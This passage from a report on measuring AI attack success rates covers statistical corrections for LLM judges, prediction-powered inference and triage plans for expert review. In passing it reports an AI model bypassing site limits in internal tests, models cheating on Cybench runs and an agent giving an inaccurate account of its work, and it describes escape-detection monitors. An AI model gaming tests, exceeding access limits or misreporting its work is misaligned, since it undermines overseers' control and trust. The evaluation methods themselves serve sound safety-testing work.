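Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. At OpenAI, the people who receive an alert generally decide whether to stop the run. Stopping a run automatically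 will sometimes end a harmless one, but it doesn't depend on how quickly someone responds. The classifier might still have let the Philadelphia tip through, because that agent had been given real web pages to work on and wasn't trying to escape.

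## Statistical methods for using a small number of expert judgements

Anthropic's search left 9.2 million transcripts for an AI reviewer, far more than people could read. Even in a routine test, an evaluator may have machine scores for 10,000 attack attempts but only enough expert time to label 500. The evaluator can use those labels to correct the machine's total, which requires a random sample, or to find the machine's errors, which works better if the experts label the attempts it is most likely to have misjudged.

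### Correcting a rate for known errors

Statisticians call a judge's TPR its sensitivity, and they call 1 − FPR, the share of failures that it correctly rejects, its specificity. With these names, and with α still the true success rate, the earlier formula for the reported rate becomes

reported rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × α + (1 − specificity),

and solving for α gives the correction:

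true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents it for AI judges.

The SARSteer judge had a sensitivity of 0.984 and a specificity of 0.863. If 5 percent of attacks actually succeed, it should label about 18 percent as successful (0.984 × 0.05 + 0.137 × 0.95 = 0.179). Nearly three quarters of those labels would be false positives. The correction recovers the true rate: (0.179 + 0.863 − 1) / 0.847 = 0.05.

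That calculation treats the error rates as exactly known, but people have to estimate them from labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. By their variance formula, 500 random labels from a batch with a true rate of 5 percent would leave a margin of error of ±3.5 percentage points, even with unlimited scores from the judge. The margin would be smaller, at ±1.9 points, if the experts ignored the judge and counted the successes among their 500 labels.

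Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the correction beats simple counting. For a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures, their result implies that it must be right at least 85 percent of the time. Even at 90 percent accuracy, the correction helps only if the true success rate is between 17 and 83 percent. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Security evaluators often measure success rates of a few percent, where the correction is least useful.

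*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler adjustment, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This corrects for false alarms but not for successes that the judge missed. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier flagged 33 of 1,040 responses, and 27 of those were real successes. Scaling by precision would lower its reported rate from 3.2 to 2.6 percent, although the rate based on human labels was 4.6 percent.

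### Error rates borrowed from another test

Labelling would be much cheaper if the judge's error rates could be estimated once and reused in every later test. Reuse works if only the share of successful attacks changes, but not if the judge makes mistakes more often on the new responses, which can easily happen with a new attack. For example, one attack might produce short refusals that are easy to recognise, while another might produce long refusals that discuss the weapon in question.

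Suppose the SARSteer judge wrongly flagged 20 percent of a new attack's failures as successes, instead of 13.7 percent. If the true success rate were 5 percent, the judge would report 24 percent, and correcting this with the old error rates would give 12 percent. If it wrongly flagged only 5 percent of failures, the corrected rate would be about −5 percent. An evaluator would see that a negative rate is wrong, but might accept 12 percent as plausible.

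The labels from Wan and colleagues show the same failure when error rates measured on one model are applied to another. On Llama-2, the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of 22 successes and raised 6 false alarms. Using those error rates to correct the classifier's results on Llama-3 would lower the reported success rate from 1.9 percent to 0.9 percent, further from the 5.0 percent found with human labels.

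Error rates also differ by subject and type of attack. The automated scorer in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) agreed with people on 89 percent of 600 responses, but it missed 33 percent of the real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4 percent of those in cybersecurity. In *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on groups of agents, the judge's F1 was 100 percent for two kinds of injected instruction and 75 percent for agents that contradict one another. The *TAMAS* scores are rough because they come from 140 labelled logs spread over six attacks, but they give little reason to assume that a judge's accuracy on one attack will hold for another.

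Using AI judges to compare models is even riskier. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased the apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95 percent interval of 19 to 49 points.

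The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was only 0.09 for this judge on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Fiedler recommends calculating this quantity separately for each model before sharing error rates between them, but this check isn't a complete safeguard. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the check found no clear difference, but the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

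### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids borrowed error rates by measuring the judge's net error on the batch under test. The judge scores everything, people label a random sample, and the evaluator adds the average difference between the two on that sample:

estimate = judge's rate on everything + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample).

Suppose the judge flags 1,793 of 10,000 attempts, or 17.9 percent. Experts label a random sample of 500 and find 25 successes (5 percent), while the judge flags 90 of the same 500 (18 percent). The estimated success rate is 17.9 + 5 − 18 = 4.9 percent. A poor judge makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it.

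The method assumes that the human labels are right and that the sample represents the batch. Labels from an old test can break the second assumption even if the judge's error rates haven't changed. In the SARSteer sample, the judge overstated the rate by 8 percentage points. Subtracting 8 points from the 17.9 percent in the example would give 9.9 percent, about twice the true rate. The error-rate correction would give the right answer here, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. But judges' error rates seem to vary between models and attacks, so a fresh random sample is safer for security tests when evaluators can get one labelled.

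A refined version, PPI++, also chooses how much weight to give the machine scores. When the judge is uninformative, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate falls back on the human labels. The table shows approximate margins of error in percentage points, at 95 percent confidence, for 500 random labels, unlimited machine scores and a judge with SARSteer's error rates:

| True success rate | Human labels alone | Error-rate correction | Prediction-powered | PPI++ |
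|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±1.9 | ±3.5 | ±3.0 | ±1.7 |
| 50% | ±4.4 | ±2.7 | ±2.4 | ±2.3 |

When the true success rate is 50 percent, PPI++ uses a judge's scores to make 500 human labels as informative as about 1,800 human labels alone. When the rate is 5 percent, the 500 labels are only as informative as about 650. At that rate, the judge's false alarms greatly outnumber the real successes, so its scores add little to the human labels.

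PPI++ also did best in the comparison of Gemma and Qwen, but it wasn't reliable there either. With separate labels for each model, it correctly put Gemma ahead in biology, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points excluded the true value. The separate labels are also the method's main expense, since an evaluator who tests ten models with 500 labels each has to pay for 5,000.

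### "LLM judges on trial"

AISI's *LLM judges on trial*, a post from July 2025, introduces a way to estimate a judge's bias in the same analysis that compares the models under test. The full account is by Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*. Their statistical model treats each score as the result of several influences added together. In its simplest form for comparing two AI models, the underlying score is

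β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model,

where "grader" is +1 for the automated judge and −1 for a person, and "model" is +1 for model A and −1 for model B. The gap between judge and person is then 2β₁, and the gap between the AI models is 2β₂. For scores from 1 to 10, the analysis also estimates where on the underlying scale one score ends and the next begins, because the step from 5 to 6 may be larger than the step from 9 to 10. It is Bayesian, so it returns a range of plausible values for each quantity.

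In one example, two AI models answer the same 50 questions, and a person and an AI judge grade all 100 answers. The analysis shows that the judge grades more strictly than the person and that model A is better than model B. Adding terms to the statistical model can show whether the judge favours models from its own family, prefers longer answers, or disagrees with people mainly on certain questions, which experts could then review.

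The method can also explain why graders disagree. In another example, agreement between the graders was worse than chance, but it rose substantially after the researchers adjusted for each grader's general strictness or leniency. Most of the disagreement therefore came from graders using the scale differently, which rewriting the scale might fix. If the graders had disagreed about which answers were better, they would have needed a clearer rubric.

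All of these examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover patterns the researchers built into the data, but not how well it works on real security results. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a later version of the paper, adds that the method can correct for biases as well as detect them, but its demonstrations are also simulated. The human scores are the reference throughout.

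The simple version also assumes that the judge is equally strict with both models, much as a shared correction does. For yes-or-no scores, it assumes that the judge multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for both models, which can give very different results from assuming constant error rates. A judge that reports 18 percent when the true rate is 5 percent has multiplied the odds by about four. With a true rate of 50 percent, the same factor would give 81 percent, whereas SARSteer's error rates would give 56 percent. Adding a separate term for each pair of grader and model relaxes the assumption of equal strictness, but then people must label some output from every model, as they must for prediction-powered inference.

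### How much reading a rare behaviour takes

All these methods estimate how common something is. An evaluator may first want to know whether it happens at all. CAISI found successful cheating in at least 0.3 percent of its Cybench runs. At that rate, each randomly chosen transcript has a 99.7 percent chance of showing nothing, and the chance that n transcripts all show nothing is 0.997ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, this must fall to 5 percent:

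n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.997 ≈ 1,000.

Dividing 3 by the rate gives roughly the number of runs a reviewer must read at random for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case. The number is smaller when the whole collection is small. The 0.3 percent rate came from four runs, which implies a total of about 1,300, and reading roughly 700 of those would have been enough. All four were by GPT-5 or o3, so a reviewer who started with the newest models would probably have found a case much sooner.

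A person needs about 40 minutes to read 10,000 words, a common length for agent transcripts, so reading 1,000 such transcripts would take about 670 hours. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against hidden instructions, seven expert red teamers worked a total of 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000, or roughly $140 an hour. They wrote attacks, but if expert readers cost the same, reading the 1,000 transcripts would cost more than $90,000 and might turn up only one case. Estimating the 0.3 percent rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 11,500 transcripts.

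### Triage by disagreement

Triage shortens the search by sending reviewers the cases most likely to matter. The simplest rule is to read whatever the judge flags, but this saves little work when the judge is crude. *Agentic Security* (2026) estimates that the pattern-matching scorers supplied with most attack-testing software catch about 90 percent of real successes and wrongly flag about 30 percent of harmless replies. At those rates, if 1 percent of attacks succeed, an expert would read 34 flagged replies for each real success.

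Disagreement between scorers can be a much better guide than random sampling to which responses a human should read. Wan and colleagues ran eight scorers on 1,040 responses. The scorers disagreed on 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes that the human annotator found. Someone who read only those 112, or 11 percent of the responses, would have found 81 percent of the successes. A random sample of 112 would have contained about five successes.

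The eight scorers unanimously accepted another 10 responses and unanimously rejected 918. Llama Guard 3 missed only three successes in the whole set, so at most three can be among the 918, and at least six of the 10 accepted responses must be real successes. A reviewer who read the 112 and the 10 would therefore have found between 45 and 48 of the 48 successes. This is encouraging for triage, but it comes from a single annotator and from plain text responses by two older models.

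The number of successes among the unanimous rejections is known only because the annotator read every case. A team that read only the disputed cases couldn't tell whether there were three or 30. Adding judges doesn't necessarily help, because they can all make the same mistakes, as they did in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Short of reading every case, a random sample is the only check that doesn't depend on what the judges noticed.

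Such a sample has to be fairly large. If people read 100 of the 918 rejected responses and found no successes, the rest could still contain up to about 25, at 95 percent confidence. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of a safeguard for agents, found no missed attacks in its audits of runs that the judges had marked as failures, but it warns against concluding that the judges never miss one.

Those audits drew equal numbers of judged successes and judged failures. This is efficient for finding false alarms, but calculating the judge's sensitivity directly from the sample is misleading. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 attempts as successes and is right about 80 of them, but 18 of the 900 it clears are also successes. It misses 18 of 98 successes, or 18 percent. A sample of 50 flagged and 50 cleared attempts would contain, on average, 40 successes that it caught and one that it missed, an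 apparent miss rate of 2 percent.

Evaluators can correct this by weighting. In the example, each flagged attempt in the sample represents 2 attempts and each cleared one represents 18, so the estimate becomes 80 caught and 18 missed. A team can use the same method to read every disputed case but only a tenth of the undisputed ones, counting each success among the undisputed cases ten times. The team has to choose the undisputed cases at random and record the proportion it read.

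Triage is harder to analyse when it changes as labels come in. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assumes that earlier results don't affect which items people label next. Newer versions of the method relax this assumption, but keeping a separate random sample is easier for a small team.

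### Savings, fatigue and over-reliance

The measured savings in human work come from other fields. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (Azamnouri, Le and colleagues, 2026) summarises two results. In clinical assessment, a language model reduced evaluation time by 96 percent compared with human experts. In software engineering, models could replace 9 to 33 percent of manual annotation without a statistically significant change in agreement between raters, provided that items were assigned to the model based on its confidence.

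The 9 to 33 percent saving is a better guide for a security team than the 96 percent saving, because people still labelled the remaining items. The 96 percent figure compares a model's speed with a person's, and a team that also has to check the model's work would save less. Even the lower range may not carry over to long agent transcripts, where a model can be wrong with high confidence. When successful attacks are rare, a change too small to be statistically significant may still matter.

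Nobody seems to have measured how fatigue affects the people who read these transcripts, or how often they defer to a machine's verdict. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) describes a study design that could help measure deference, but reports no data from it. Analysts would see the same finding under labels ranging from a cautious hedge to a statement that the system had observed a change in the target. The evidence so far is anecdotal. For example, peralice initially trusted Fable 5.2's inaccurate account of its work.

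Even occasional deference to the judge would bias the corrected estimate. In the example with a true rate of 5 percent, the SARSteer judge wrongly flags about 13 percent of all attempts. If reviewers accepted one in five of those false alarms, they would add 2.6 points to the human success rate, and the prediction-powered inference estimate would be 7.6 percent. More labels wouldn't help, since they would contain the same error.

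Software can make reviewers more likely to defer to a scanner's results. Meridian Labs' *Workflow*, the guide to the transcript tool Inspect Scout, says people can add labels while viewing those results and describes this as often very natural. This is convenient for debugging a scanner, but those labels aren't blind. People can also label from the plain transcript view, which is better for labels used to measure the scanner's accuracy.

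### Dividing 100 expert hours

Suppose a team has run one kind of hijacking attack 2,000 times against one agent. Three automated judges from different developers have scored every run, about 5 percent of the attacks really succeeded, and an expert needs ten minutes to label a transcript. At $140 an hour, 100 hours cost about $14,000 and allow at most 600 readings. One reasonable division is:

| Hours | Work |
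|---|---|
| 10 | Two experts separately label the same 20 pilot runs, compare notes and settle the rubric |
| 50 | Experts label 300 randomly chosen runs without seeing any judge's verdict |
| 12 | A second expert relabels 72 of those 300 without seeing the first label |
| 20 | Experts read 120 other runs on which the judges disagree |
| 8 | Experts adjudicate disputes and repeat some early labels to check for fatigue |

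Reviewers spend half their time on the 300 random runs because the published success rate depends on them. These runs should contain about 15 successes. If one of the judges is as accurate as SARSteer's, PPI++ would estimate the success rate for all 2,000 runs to within about 2 percentage points either way. The sample also tests for successes that every judge misses. If the judges unanimously rejected about 88 percent of runs, as in the eight-scorer comparison, the sample would include about 265 such runs. Even if reviewers found no successes among those, the whole batch could still contain up to 18 that every judge rejected.

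The second expert reads every run that the first labelled a success, plus a random fifth of the others. Each overlooked success in that fifth represents about five in the sample, so finding one would raise the estimated count from 15 to about 20. Because a single transcript can change the estimate this much, a team that finds an overlooked success should move some of the triage hours to more second readings.

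Experts review the 120 disputed runs to learn how the attacks work and where the judges go wrong. If successes are as concentrated as they were in the eight-scorer comparison, experts would find about 42 successes in these runs, compared with six in a random 120. The team must exclude these labels from the success rate unless it weights them. If cheating occurs in 0.3 percent of runs, the random sample has only about a 60 percent chance of including a case, so the team should spend some of the triage hours on runs flagged by a deliberately broad scanner, such as one that flags any internet use.

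The plan covers only one attack on one agent. Splitting the random sample between three attacks would leave 100 runs for each and a margin of about 4 points, too wide to tell a 5 percent success rate from 8 percent. If transcripts were longer and took 40 minutes each to review, 50 hours would cover only 75 runs, with a margin of about 5 points. The team would then do better to stop trying to estimate the success rate precisely and spend most of its time on disputed runs, while keeping a small random sample in case all three judges have missed something common.
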